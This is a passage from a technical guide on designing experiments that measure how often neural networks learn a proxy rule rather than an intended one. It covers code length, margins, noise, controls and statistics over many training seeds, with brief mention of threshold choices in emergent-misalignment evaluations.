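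Donoway and colleagues point out that a single label can provide far more than one bit of information about the underlying rule. If the learner gives equal weight to 1,024 rules and only one predicts the observed label, that label removes 10 bits of uncertainty. With two classes, Donoway and colleagues cap a label's contribution to code length at 1 bit. That cap is right on average over the possible rules, but this label had a probability of 1 in 1,024, so encoding it would take 10 bits.

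If two rules both fit the training data and the learner chooses between them in proportion to their weights, the odds in favor of the shorter rule are 2 to the power of the difference in their code lengths.

| Difference | Odds for the simpler rule | Expected wins for the other rule in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 33 |
| 3 bits | 8 to 1 | 11 |
| 5 bits | 32 to 1 | 3 |
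| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1 |
| 36 bits | 69 billion to 1 | 0 |

The 36-bit difference between rules A and B would therefore hide rule B completely. The designer would have to bring the rules within a few bits of each other to see both.

Real networks need not follow this formula. The shortest code in Lovering and colleagues' number sequences was 290 bits, so the formula would put the odds against a second rule with a code 10% longer at about 500 million to one. If networks followed it, even small differences between rules would nearly always give one-sided counts. Measurement error can easily be larger than a few bits, so code length is unlikely to predict a selection frequency accurately even if the formula holds.

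The shape of the learning curve may also matter. With the same five blocks, losses of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and losses of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.125 and 0 both give a total of 43 bits. A network makes earlier progress on the first rule but takes longer to finish learning it. When both rules fit all the data, that early progress could determine which one the network learns. The idealized learner would choose each rule half the time, but a real network might nearly always choose the first.

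### Predicting when networks switch rules

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether code lengths can predict which feature a network uses. In their theory, a learner chooses the rule with the lowest total cost, which is the rule's code length plus N times its average loss, where N is the number of training examples. A simple but inaccurate rule is cheaper when N is small. A complex and accurate one becomes cheaper when the bits it saves on the labels have paid for its longer code, which happens at

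N = (difference in code length) ÷ (difference in average loss)

Suppose colour gives the correct label 75% of the time, so a learner using it loses at least 0.81 bits per example, and a digit's shape gives the correct label every time. If the shape rule takes 500 more bits to encode than the colour rule, the learner should switch from colour to shape at about 620 examples.

Marty and colleagues used a version of the coloured-digit task in which each picture came from one of two environments. In one environment, digits of five and above were red and lower digits were green. In the other, the colours were reversed. If three quarters of the pictures came from the first environment, colour alone predicted 75% of the labels.

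In another version, both environments were equally common, so colour alone could not predict the label. The last column of pixels contained a watermark, a random pattern of 32 black or white pixels that identified the environment. Colour and watermark together determined the label. In the main example of this version, the researchers also reversed 15% of the digit labels before colouring the pictures. Digit shape could then predict only 85% of the labels, while colour and watermark still predicted all of them. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise every pattern, so increasing the number of patterns per environment from 1 to 100 made the colour-and-watermark rule more complex without making it less predictive.

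To measure each rule's code length, they randomly shuffled all the other features and trained networks on datasets of increasing size. They also included partly learned rules, which have shorter codes and higher losses. They used these measurements to predict a switch point for each version of the task. They then trained networks on the original data and shuffled one feature at a time in the test pictures. The observed switch point was the dataset size at which shuffling the second feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the first.

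The predicted and observed switch points were close, with a correlation of 0.976. As the dataset grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one version and from shape to watermarks in the other. Using more watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the amount of data can sometimes protect an intended rule if the proxy is more accurate but also more complex.

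Marty and colleagues' theory treats the features as separate and has the learner abandon one completely when it switches to another. Real networks changed gradually and could use both near the switch point. Marty and colleagues say they would need to extend the theory to features that interact or only partly predict the label. They tested only small, fully connected networks, because measuring code length requires training a new network to convergence for every dataset size.

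Marty and colleagues also don't report how often training selected each feature. For datasets above 500 examples, they averaged three runs per dataset size. A gradual change in such an average could come from networks that each use both features, or from some networks switching earlier than others.

In this theory, a switch point exists only if the rules differ in predictivity. If both fit every example, their average loss is the same, and the theory favors the simpler rule however many examples there are. Adding data would therefore not balance two rules in a fully underspecified task, so the designer has to change the complexity of one of them.

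### Finding the break-even setting

The designer first trains networks on each rule alone, with the other rule's answers unrelated to the label. Warstadt and colleagues used the same method to check that each rule is learnable, and it also gives the two code lengths. Repeating this at several complexity settings shows roughly where the code lengths are equal, which is a good place to begin the search. For a pretrained model, the measurement should start from the pretrained weights.

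The designer then combines the rules in a fully underspecified task and trains a group of networks at each of several settings around that point. Suppose the proxy is a three-bit parity and the intended rule is a four-bit parity on other bits. The designer makes the intended rule easier by multiplying its four bits by a scale factor a, the same kind of amplification that Hermann and colleagues used. Suppose 50 networks at each setting give these results, with every network learning one rule or the other.

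| Scale factor a | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that learn the intended rule | 3 | 11 | 26 | 41 | 47 |

An S-shaped logistic curve fits these counts well:

frequency of the intended rule = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − a₀)/w))

Here a₀ is the break-even setting and w describes how gradually the outcome changes. In the best fit, a₀ is about 1.39, give or take roughly 0.05, and w is about 0.145. The curve uses all 250 runs to locate the break-even setting, so it is more reliable than choosing the group closest to 25 out of 50. The value of w also gives a scale for later comparisons. If a different optimiser moved the break-even setting to 1.54, the shift would be about one w, which would change the odds at any given setting by a factor of 2.7.

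*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* includes a similar curve, which relates a model's average reward on disambiguating prompts to the ratio of the two features' code lengths when the training prompts don't favor either feature. The curve compares different pairs of features, which may also differ in ways other than code length. In a summary of the earlier work with Jha and colleagues, Lovering notes that the work did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Changing one complexity setting while keeping the rules the same is a better test of this.

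The reinforcement learning study also excluded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature. Excluding them can distort the count of how often each rule is learned if models learning the harder rule fail more often. If the designer counts failed runs and runs that reach a third solution separately, the break-even setting is where the intended rule and the proxy are learned equally often, even if each is learned in only 30% of runs.

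Finally, the designer swaps the roles and repeats the experiment. In the example, the four-bit parity becomes the proxy and moves to the positions that the three-bit parity occupied. If only the complexity of the rules matters, the four-bit parity should again need a scale factor of about 1.39 to break even. A clearly different value would mean that something else affects the result, such as the position of the bits or stopping training based on accuracy on the intended rule. The match holds only for the network and training method the designer used, so adding layers, for example, could change the break-even scale factor.

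### The circularity problem

The designer chose the break-even setting because SGD learns each rule half the time there. The even split therefore cannot show that SGD has no bias toward either rule. If SGD has a strong bias toward rules that use fewer bits, for example, the designer has offset it by making the four-bit rule easier.

Matching by code length has a similar problem if the designer measures code length with SGD. Yang, Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average summed excess loss is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. But they measure that description length relative to the weights that the same training method tends to produce, so weights that training produces often have short descriptions. Equal code lengths would therefore already reflect much of SGD's bias, and an even count would mainly show that how SGD learns the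 rules separately predicts how it learns them together. The same caution applies to Marty and colleagues' correlation, since they used the same kind of network and training for both the predictions and the test.

Donoway and colleagues show that different training methods can give different code lengths for the same data and starting weights. For instance, a high learning rate might reach a lower final loss but make worse predictions at first. They consider this dependence useful because training methods differ in how efficiently they learn. The dependence helps predict what a particular method will do, but it is a problem for a designer who wants an independent standard for judging that method.

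A rule's share of weight space can provide this standard. Suppose the designer adjusts the task until weights drawn at random from those that fit the training data compute each rule equally often. Random sampling would then give the proxy in about 50 of 100 networks. If 80 of 100 networks trained with SGD learn the proxy, SGD has shifted the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. This is probably because SGD learns the proxy faster, which the designer can test by comparing the rules' code lengths.

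The designer can also start from SGD's break-even setting and measure the weight-space shares there. If the proxy has a 20% share but SGD learns it half the time, SGD has again multiplied the proxy's odds by four. The 50% result is informative here because the designer can compare it with the 20% from random sampling. A setting between the two break-even points may be best, since both rules are then more likely to appear often enough to measure under both SGD and random sampling.

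## Finding hidden differences that decide the result

Two rules can both fit every training example yet differ in ways that favour one for reasons unrelated to its complexity. The cue for one rule may have larger values in the input, vary less within a class or come in fewer versions. Finding the break-even setting doesn't remove such a difference. For example, if the proxy's cue has larger values, the designer will reach an even split by making the proxy harder to learn, and may wrongly conclude that the two rules are equally simple.

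### Larger margins from the same weights

In one example, each input has two numbers. The proxy uses the first, which is +2 or −2, and the intended rule uses the second, which is +1 or −1. In training, both numbers have the same sign as the label. Each rule depends only on the sign of one number, so neither is more complex. A linear model multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so its margin is 2w₁ + w₂ on every training example. The table compares three models with weights of the same total size (w₁² + w₂² = 1). The last column gives the margin for the intended answer when the two numbers have opposite signs, so a negative value means the model follows the proxy.

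| Model | w₁ | w₂ | Training margin | Training loss | Margin when cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cue only | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Proxy cue only | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −2.00 |
| Best mixture | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.10 | −1.34 |

Gradient descent learns a mixture of the two cues. Every training example moves the weights in the direction (2, 1), so weights that start at zero keep that ratio. The proxy then contributes four times as much to the output as the intended cue, because its weight and its input are both twice as large. If the proxy's input were only ±1.1, it would contribute 1.21 times as much, and the model would still follow it in every run. Similarly, a slightly shorter path to one of two objects can decide which one an agent chooses.

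The main symptom is that rescaling a cue changes which rule the model learns, even though both rules still give the same answers. To check for this, the designer can train a model on each cue alone and compare the losses at equal weight size, as in the first two rows of the table. If the losses differ, the designer can rescale one cue until they match.

Puli and colleagues prove that favouring large margins can lead a model to use a proxy even when it is less accurate than the intended feature. Their linear model relied on the proxy for most examples and used noise to fit the exceptions, where the proxy gives the wrong label. Each input has 300 numbers: a proxy of ±10, an intended feature of ±1 and 298 numbers of random noise. Copying one exception's noise into the weights, with the sign of that example's label, adds about 298 units to its margin but typically changes any other example's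 margin by only about 17. Using the proxy for most examples and noise for the exceptions can therefore require smaller weights than using the intended feature for all of them.

Their proof requires that fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, that there is enough noise relative to the number of exceptions, and that the proxy is large enough. It also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, so excess weights can't be the whole explanation. In their experiment, the model was right on about 90% of new examples where the proxy matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

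They then tried losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and rise beyond it, which encourages the same margin on every example. In the linear task, only the intended feature can give every example the same margin, and models trained this way learned it. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. When λ = 1, these losses are less useful, and matching the scale of the cues is a more direct control. In the two-number example, every solution to 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives all the training examples the same margin, including the solution that uses only the proxy.

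### Distinct examples and repeated ones

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur consider a task where the intended cue and the proxy are each a single number, and the training data contain a few exceptions to the proxy. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 put no weight on the proxy, however rare the exceptions are. Yet trained classifiers do rely on proxies in tasks that seem just as easy. The paper explains this with two properties of the data, geometric skew and statistical skew.

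Geometric skew arises because real cues come in many versions. A linear classifier needs larger weights to separate thousands of different handwritten digits than to separate a few dozen. It can keep its weights smaller by using a two-valued proxy for most of the examples and the digits' shapes only for the exceptions. Let r be the weight size needed to fit the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples by shape. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on a ±1 proxy is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the proxy's weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the proxy lowers a margin by at least 1.2, which makes the classifier wrong on examples whose margin was 1. If r is close to 1, the upper bound is close to zero, and the classifier barely uses the proxy.

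This matters for a task that pairs 50,000 different photographs with a border in one of two colours. Networks need larger weights to use the photographs than to use the border, so the border has an advantage even if they can learn both rules perfectly. If this advantage is affecting the result, adding new photographs will probably make networks rely more on the border. The designer can control for this by giving both cues the same number of distinct versions, or by varying the number of distinct photographs while keeping the number of training examples fixed.

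Statistical skew comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. Early in training, every example has about the same influence, so the model puts weight on the proxy because it correlates with the label. Later gradients are much smaller and take a very long time to undo this. For example, take a model with two cues of ±1, weights that start at zero and a loss of e^(−margin), where the intended cue always matches the label and the proxy matches it in a fraction λ of training examples. If the steps are small and t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the two weights add up to ln(1 + 2λt), and the intended cue's weight exceeds the proxy's by ln(1 + 2(1 − λ)t).

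| Agreement rate λ | Proxy weight ÷ intended weight at t = 1,000 | At t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training a thousand times longer only roughly halves the model's reliance on the proxy. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for other tasks without geometric skew, where the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Two conditions with the same rules can therefore give different results if one trains for longer.

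To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with the proxy matching the label and one with the proxy contradicting it. They then repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Repetition adds no distinct examples, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the repeated data still relied more on the proxy, both in a digit task and in a colour photograph task.

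### A cleaner signal

Two cues can have the same average size but different amounts of noise. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as the standard deviation of its noise divided by its magnitude. In the two-layer network they analyse, trained with squared error, a feature's contribution to the output at first grows at a rate proportional to the square of its magnitude, multiplied by how much more often it appears with one label than with the other. When λ = 1, the proxy appears with each label as often as the intended feature does, so a proxy twice as large gains influence four times as fast, as in the two-number example.

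By the end of this nearly linear stage of training, noise affects how much the network can use the intended feature. If few examples contradict the proxy, the intended feature's contribution to the output on the other examples is at most about √2 times the proxy's noise-to-signal ratio divided by the intended feature's ratio. With ratios of 0.1 for the proxy and 1 for the intended feature, the limit is about 0.14, while the correct output is +1 or −1. With equal ratios, the limit is 1.41, which no longer rules out heavy use of the intended feature. Yang, Gan and colleagues argue that the network keeps relying on the proxy after this stage because the loss on most examples is already near zero.

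Even in a linear model, a modest difference in noise between the cues has a large effect on how much the model relies on each. Suppose both cues average ±1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the proxy and 0.2 on the intended cue. Minimising squared error then gives the proxy four times the weight of the intended cue. Both cues still have the right sign in essentially every example, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the difference.

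Noise also helps explain why Lim and colleagues still found a preference for shortcuts after penalising large margins. They show that a very strong penalty gives a linear network the same decision boundary as squared error, which has its own bias when the data are noisy. Their formula can be applied to two clusters of examples at right angles, both at distance 1 from the origin, with 45% and 5% of the data. With a noise variance of 0.01, the network gives the clusters' directions weights of 0.98 and 0.83. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the larger cluster's direction gets over six times as much weight.

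If adding the same noise to both cues changes which rule the network learns, noise is probably affecting the count. The designer can measure how much each cue varies within a class and adjust that variation until the noise-to-signal ratios match. In images, the number of pixels a cue covers also matters. When Lim and colleagues enlarged a white patch from one pixel to 7 by 7, the patch became more available to the network.

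### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With plain SGD, this has the same effect as a penalty on squared weight size. In the two-number example, a margin of 5 requires a squared weight size of 25 with the intended cue but only 6.25 with the proxy. Two rules that reach the same loss without weight decay may therefore no longer be tied when the designer turns it on.

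Weight decay doesn't always help the proxy, though. Puli and colleagues trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair, with gender as the proxy. Accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender varied by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and weight decay, and was highest when both were large. The researchers think the large values made training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. Since they changed both settings together, this comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from weight decay.

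If the selection frequency changes with weight decay while accuracy on each cue alone stays the same, that is a sign of a hidden difference. A designer can repeat the experiment with no weight decay and with several levels of it, and report all the results.

### Networks that can use only one cue

The same proxy can affect one network and not another. Murali and colleagues marked even and odd digits with a white patch in different corners. A fully connected network that has learned the patch's location fails when the patch appears at random in the test data. Deep Sets is unaffected because it ignores the positions of the pieces it processes, so it processes a patch on the left the same way as one on the right.

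If 100 Deep Sets networks all classified by the digit, the result would not show whether training prefers digits to patches. One sign of this problem is that the losing rule's selection frequency stays at zero however easy the designer makes that rule. Training the same kind of network on the losing cue alone shows whether it can learn that cue.

Changing the architecture can also affect both rules. A network that ignores the positions of the pieces cannot use the arrangement of a digit's strokes, so the intended rule may also be harder to learn.

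### A third cue that nobody labelled

An unlabelled cue can decide the result, so balancing the obvious features may not be enough. Such a cue may have decided the result with the face photographs, where age, gender and ethnicity together failed to explain the networks' answers. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between the tint and the animal. Accuracy still fell by at least about 20% when every test photograph was green. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which a person looking at the photographs would not see.

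A known proxy can also obscure a second one. The UrbanCars dataset pairs city and country cars with a background and a nearby object, such as a fireplug or a cow, each of which matches the car's label 95% of the time. Yang, Gan and colleagues report that two existing methods for reducing reliance on proxies tended to reduce it for one cue while increasing it for the other. A designer who tested only the background could conclude that a network had learned to recognise cars when it had learned to detect fireplugs instead.

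Some methods can find cues that the designer didn't think of. Yang, Gan and colleagues grouped the images in each class by the network's output early in training. In a set of ordinary photographs, inspecting the groups revealed that the network associated green leaves with insects, which explained why it often mistook frogs for insects. Murali and colleagues look for training images that a network classifies in its first few layers even though the task should be hard. They tested this on X-rays of collapsed lungs, where earlier research had identified chest drains as a proxy, and found that the network's first layers picked up the drains. Doctors insert these drains as treatment, so they are a sign that someone has already made the diagnosis. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the patients with collapsed lungs had drains and 0.74 when they didn't.

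Once the designer suspects a cue, they can shuffle it across the labels to test whether the network depends on it. If accuracy stays high when the designer shuffles both known cues together, the network must be using something else.

### Test inputs unlike anything in training

A classifier gives an answer even when neither rule applies, and the designer can mistake that answer for evidence of which rule it learned. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every training photograph, then made the line brighter in the test photographs. Accuracy fell by at least about 27%. The line carried no information about the label, so the network can't have been using it as a proxy, and accuracy fell because the brighter line disturbed the network's calculations.

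The same problem can affect tests that remove a cue. Murali and colleagues replaced the proxy half of their joined images with blank pixels, which the networks had never seen in training. Accuracy stayed near 99% when the proxy was a vehicle photograph, so blank pixels did not disrupt every network. Without those results, an accuracy of 50% could mean either that the network relied on the proxy or that the blank half had disrupted it. Shuffling the halves is safer because every part of the test image also appears in training images.

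Inputs with neither cue reveal a network's default answer. If a network answers "truck" for 90% of images that contain no digit or vehicle, it may also answer "truck" when the cues conflict in a way it can't handle. In a test where most of the digits indicate "truck", this default would look like a preference for the digit. Balancing the conflicting images across the classes prevents us from mistaking one for the other.

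### Tasks chosen for their results

A researcher who wants to show that misgeneralization is possible needs only one clear case and can adjust a task until one appears. That case doesn't show how often misgeneralization happens, because the researcher chose the task for its outcome. In Murali and colleagues' experiments, networks almost always used the clothing when the other half of the image was a vehicle and almost never when it was a digit. Publishing only one of these pairs would give a misleading picture of how networks treat clothing.

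Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher tries 20 tasks with 10 training runs each, and on every task, networks learn the proxy half the time. There is a 68% chance that at least one task will produce the proxy in 8 or more of its 10 runs. If the researcher reports only that task, the bias will seem much stronger than it is.

Choosing training settings after seeing test results has a similar effect. On the hair-colour task, Puli and colleagues' standard method scored 72.8% on the worst combination when they chose the settings and stopping point by worst-combination accuracy on a separate set of photographs. With the same training data, it scored 57.5% when they chose by accuracy averaged over the two hair colours.

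The remedy is to define the family of tasks before looking at any outcomes. The designer writes down the program that generates the tasks, the range of complexity settings, the training settings, the stopping point and the reasons for excluding a run, then draws tasks at random from the family. The designer reports every result, including those where the model always learned the intended rule. The average rate of misgeneralization applies only to that family, and it will still be high if the family contains only easy proxies.

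The designer can still search for the break-even setting if they decide beforehand how to choose it and use new seeds for the main experiment. The resulting count can show whether a change in training shifts the odds, but not how common misgeneralization is in general, since the designer chose the setting to make both rules appear.

### The controls in order

1. **Each cue alone.** Train separate networks with only one informative cue. Both groups should reach nearly perfect accuracy on new inputs.
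2. **Each cue shuffled.** Shuffle one cue at a time in the test data, then both together. With both shuffled, accuracy should fall to chance.
3. **Roles swapped.** Exchange the positions, colours or words that carry the two rules, and separately exchange which rule counts as intended. The more complex rule should win equally often.
4. **Loss compared.** Take the networks from step 1 and compare their training losses at equal weight size and after equal training. Rescale the cues or change their noise if the losses differ.
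5. **Neither cue present.** Test the networks on otherwise normal inputs that contain neither cue. They should show no strong preference for any answer.

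## Counting outcomes over many training runs

After running the controls, the designer trains the networks for the main experiment and labels each one by its answers on the disambiguating test. In a simple scheme, a network has learned the proxy if it gives the proxy's answer on at least 90% of the test inputs, and the intended rule if it gives that rule's answer on at least 90%. Any other network that fits the training data has learned a third solution. Networks that never fit the training data, and agents that can't do the task at all, count separately as failures.

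Suppose that 62 of 100 networks learn the proxy, 21 learn the intended rule and 17 learn a third solution. If the designer leaves out the 17, the proxy's share is 75%. A second condition with counts of 40, 14 and 46 would give almost the same share, 74%, although far fewer networks learned the proxy. The designer should therefore report the shares for all three outcomes. The third share can easily be large, since 93% of the functions that fit the four-bit task are close to neither rule.

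### Fixing the thresholds and the stopping point

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small Transformers on the yes/no question task, with 50 seeds for each version of the training data. They considered a model committed to the main-clause rule if its accuracy on the disambiguating questions was above 95%, and to the first-auxiliary rule if it was below 5%.

Every model answered the ordinary test questions perfectly, but some models' accuracy on the disambiguating questions rose and fell throughout training. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by testing each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes. Models that stabilized ended at either 100% or 0%, but these two clusters were clear only when the researchers left out the unstable runs. A count should include those runs with the third solutions, because they are also outcomes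 of training. The label for an unstable model can depend on when training stops, so the designer has to fix the stopping point in advance too.

Thresholds matter especially when another language model grades the answers, as in studies of emergent misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that moving the threshold for a misaligned answer from 50 to 90 changed the measured rates but not the overall effect of fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rates also depend on the choice of judge and on a small set of test questions, and that the tests can count a loss of capability as misalignment. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the answers could make the broad lesson look more or less common.

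The test also needs enough inputs to label each network reliably. A network that gives the proxy's answer 95% of the time would miss the 90% threshold by chance in about 8% of tests with 20 inputs, but in only 1% of tests with 100. Small tests can also make runs appear to differ when they don't. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs of the smaller model, but only an estimated 0.21 would remain with an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between runs.

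### A thousand episodes from one agent

Testing each agent in more episodes doesn't make up for training too few agents. If one agent goes to the proxy object in 830 of 1,000 test episodes, its true rate is probably between 81% and 85%. But it is still only one of the agents that training could have produced, and the next seed might produce one that always goes to the intended object.

Treating episodes from the same training run as independent is a mistake that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) calls pseudoreplication. In the paper's example, simulating a million data packets in a single run gives one experimental unit observed a million times. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each run to one number and calculating the statistics from those numbers.

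The size of the error follows from a standard formula. With k networks and m test inputs for each, the effective number of observations is

km ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between networks. Suppose that 15 of 20 networks always follow the proxy, the other 5 never do, and each answers 1,000 inputs. Then ρ = 1, and the 20,000 answers are worth only 20 observations. Treating them as independent would put the proxy's frequency between 74.4% and 75.6%, when the correct interval is about 53% to 89%. Even if ρ were 0.5, they would be worth only about 40 observations.

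Saved copies of a network from different points in training don't count as additional runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the run they came from.

### What an average can hide

Each row of this table describes ten networks that give the proxy's answer on 70% of the test inputs on average.

| Behaviour of the ten networks | Proxy | Intended | Third solution |
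|---|---|---|---|
| Seven always follow the proxy and three never do | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| All ten give the proxy's answer 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Four always follow the proxy and six guess between two answers | 4 | 0 | 6 |

In the first row, chance in training decides which rule a network learns. In the second row, every run gives much the same mixed result, so training with more seeds would add little information. You can't tell these cases apart from the average alone, yet *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) found that most papers on the effects of randomness report aggregated values and only some examine the whole distribution.

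Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found outcomes like those in the first row. They trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the networks split into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly because a larger share of runs succeeded, while the most common accuracy jumped. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably have seen only the jump.

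Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after randomly resetting its last layers 80 times and training each version further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, almost every run scored near zero. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero while others learned to give valid answers, and above 20% every run learned to. A pass/fail threshold can create artificial clusters, so they repeated the analysis with the loss, which varies continuously. The two clusters remained, and a dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak, gave p < 0.001.

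### Equal test scores, different rules

The best-known evidence that the seed can matter this much comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), who fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

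The researchers then tested the networks on sentences where a proxy rule gives the wrong answer. The rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so a network following it answers that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. By a 90% threshold, none of the 100 networks had learned the intended rule for them. The same networks differed much less on passive sentences, where all of them scored 4% or less and so nearly always followed the proxy.

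The networks may fall into two groups, even though their scores look like a continuous spread. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues, who divided the 100 networks into those that did relatively well on the difficult sentences and those that failed badly. The two groups lay in separate regions of weight space, with higher loss between them.

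D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in image recognition. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with 50 different random seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. These figures don't measure how often training selects one rule over another, because pixelation makes the task harder without testing one known rule against another.

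Recent language models are stable across training runs in some behaviours and not in others. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and finds them largely stable, with some exceptions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model varied greatly on several benchmarks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three models fine-tuned with different seeds all reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but the share of problems on which they never gave the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Consistency in one behaviour is therefore weak evidence of consistency in another.

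Variation between runs may also shrink as models grow. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the answer format in every run on a mixture that had produced different outcomes across the smaller model's runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while small ones never did. But it compared the models' word predictions, and two models can agree on nearly all ordinary text and still follow different rules on unusual sentences.

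### Where the variation comes from

A seed can control the initial weights, the choice of training examples and their order. Which of these to vary depends on the research question.

| Question | Vary | Keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| How often does training on this dataset produce the proxy? | Initial weights and order | The training examples |
| How often does this kind of task produce the proxy? | All three | The program that generates the examples |
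| Do the initial weights decide the outcome? | Initial weights and order, in every combination | The training examples |
| How much variation comes from the hardware? | Nothing | All three |

A comparison with random sampling of weights belongs in the first row, because the dataset determines which weights count as fitting it.

For the third question, the designer could combine 10 sets of initial weights with 10 orders of the training data, giving 100 runs. If every network with the same initial weights learns the same rule, the initial weights decide the outcome. The 100 runs then contain only 10 independent draws, so they would give a poor estimate of the overall frequency. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* combined five sets of initial weights with three data orders and found that weights and order had about equal influence on answers to unseen kinds of sequence. Neither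 affected ordinary test accuracy.

The effects of different sources of randomness don't simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) pretrained 300-million-parameter language models, five for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Two independent effects of that size would normally combine to about 0.0105. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), varying only the initial weights of image generators produced 67% of the full standard deviation, and varying only the data order produced 51%. Any small change seems able to send training down a different path, so fixing one source of randomness may remove much less of the variation than a designer expects.

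The choice of training examples can affect results as much as the training seed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures both effects in language models trained on randomly selected web text. At 1.34 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the test score was 0.26 across selections and 0.41 across seeds. At 3.33 billion, it was 0.45 across selections and 0.09 across seeds. These estimates are rough because each group had three seeds, but they show why generalising from one dataset is risky. A chance imbalance in a single training sample could favour the same rule in all 100 runs.

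Software doesn't always use the seed as the designer expects. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) found that its seed changed the initial weights but not the shuffling, so all three runs in each group saw the examples in the same order. Printing the first few examples of each run would reveal this. Repeating a run with the same seed can also give a slightly different network, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order. In *LODESTAR* (2026), such a repeat changed the score by 0.0010, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0054 across seeds. When the designer swaps the roles of two rules at λ = 1, a few mismatched networks could therefore come from the hardware rather than a leak.

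Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model share everything it has already learned. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned all 100 of their networks from the same BERT, so the variation they measured applies only to fine-tuning from that model. They suspected that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned each of five separately pretrained models 20 times, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two stages, though five models is still a small sample for claims about pretraining.

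### How many runs a question needs

If a share p of n runs learn the proxy, the 95% Wilson interval for the true frequency is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

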